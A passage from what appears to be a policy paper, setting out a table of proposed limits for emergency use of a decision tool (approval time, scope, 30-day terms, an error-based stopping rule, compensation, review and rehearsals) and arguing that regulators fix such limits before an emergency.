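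| Decision | The regulator answers within 3 days; if lives are in immediate danger, use can start first and the request follows within 24 hours | Three days allow a short review, and a flood may not allow even that |
| Scope | 1 purpose and at most 10,000 people | A fault that harms 1 person in 1,000 would appear about 10 times |
| Length | 30 days, with 3 renewals | The maximum of 120 days matches the four-month wait in the hospital example |
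| Stopping rule | Use stops within 24 hours if errors in the latest 300 cases are 5 points above the test result | Chance alone would rarely produce so large a gap |
| Notice | Public summary within 7 days | Staff can first tell the people directly affected |
| Compensation | 3 years to claim | The US fund's one-year limit is too short for harm that people discover late |
| Review | Independent report within 60 days of the end | Investigators can still question the staff while memories are fresh |
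| Deletion | Sealed records deleted after 180 days | Injured people have 120 days after the report to ask for evidence |
| Rehearsals | 1 day a year without the tool | Staff have to be able to return to the old method |

A regulator could set looser numerical limits for a tool that only suggests an order of work than for one that decides who gets a scarce bed. It should set them before an emergency, because a hospital already using a tool will find it hard to argue for a limit that would make it stop.
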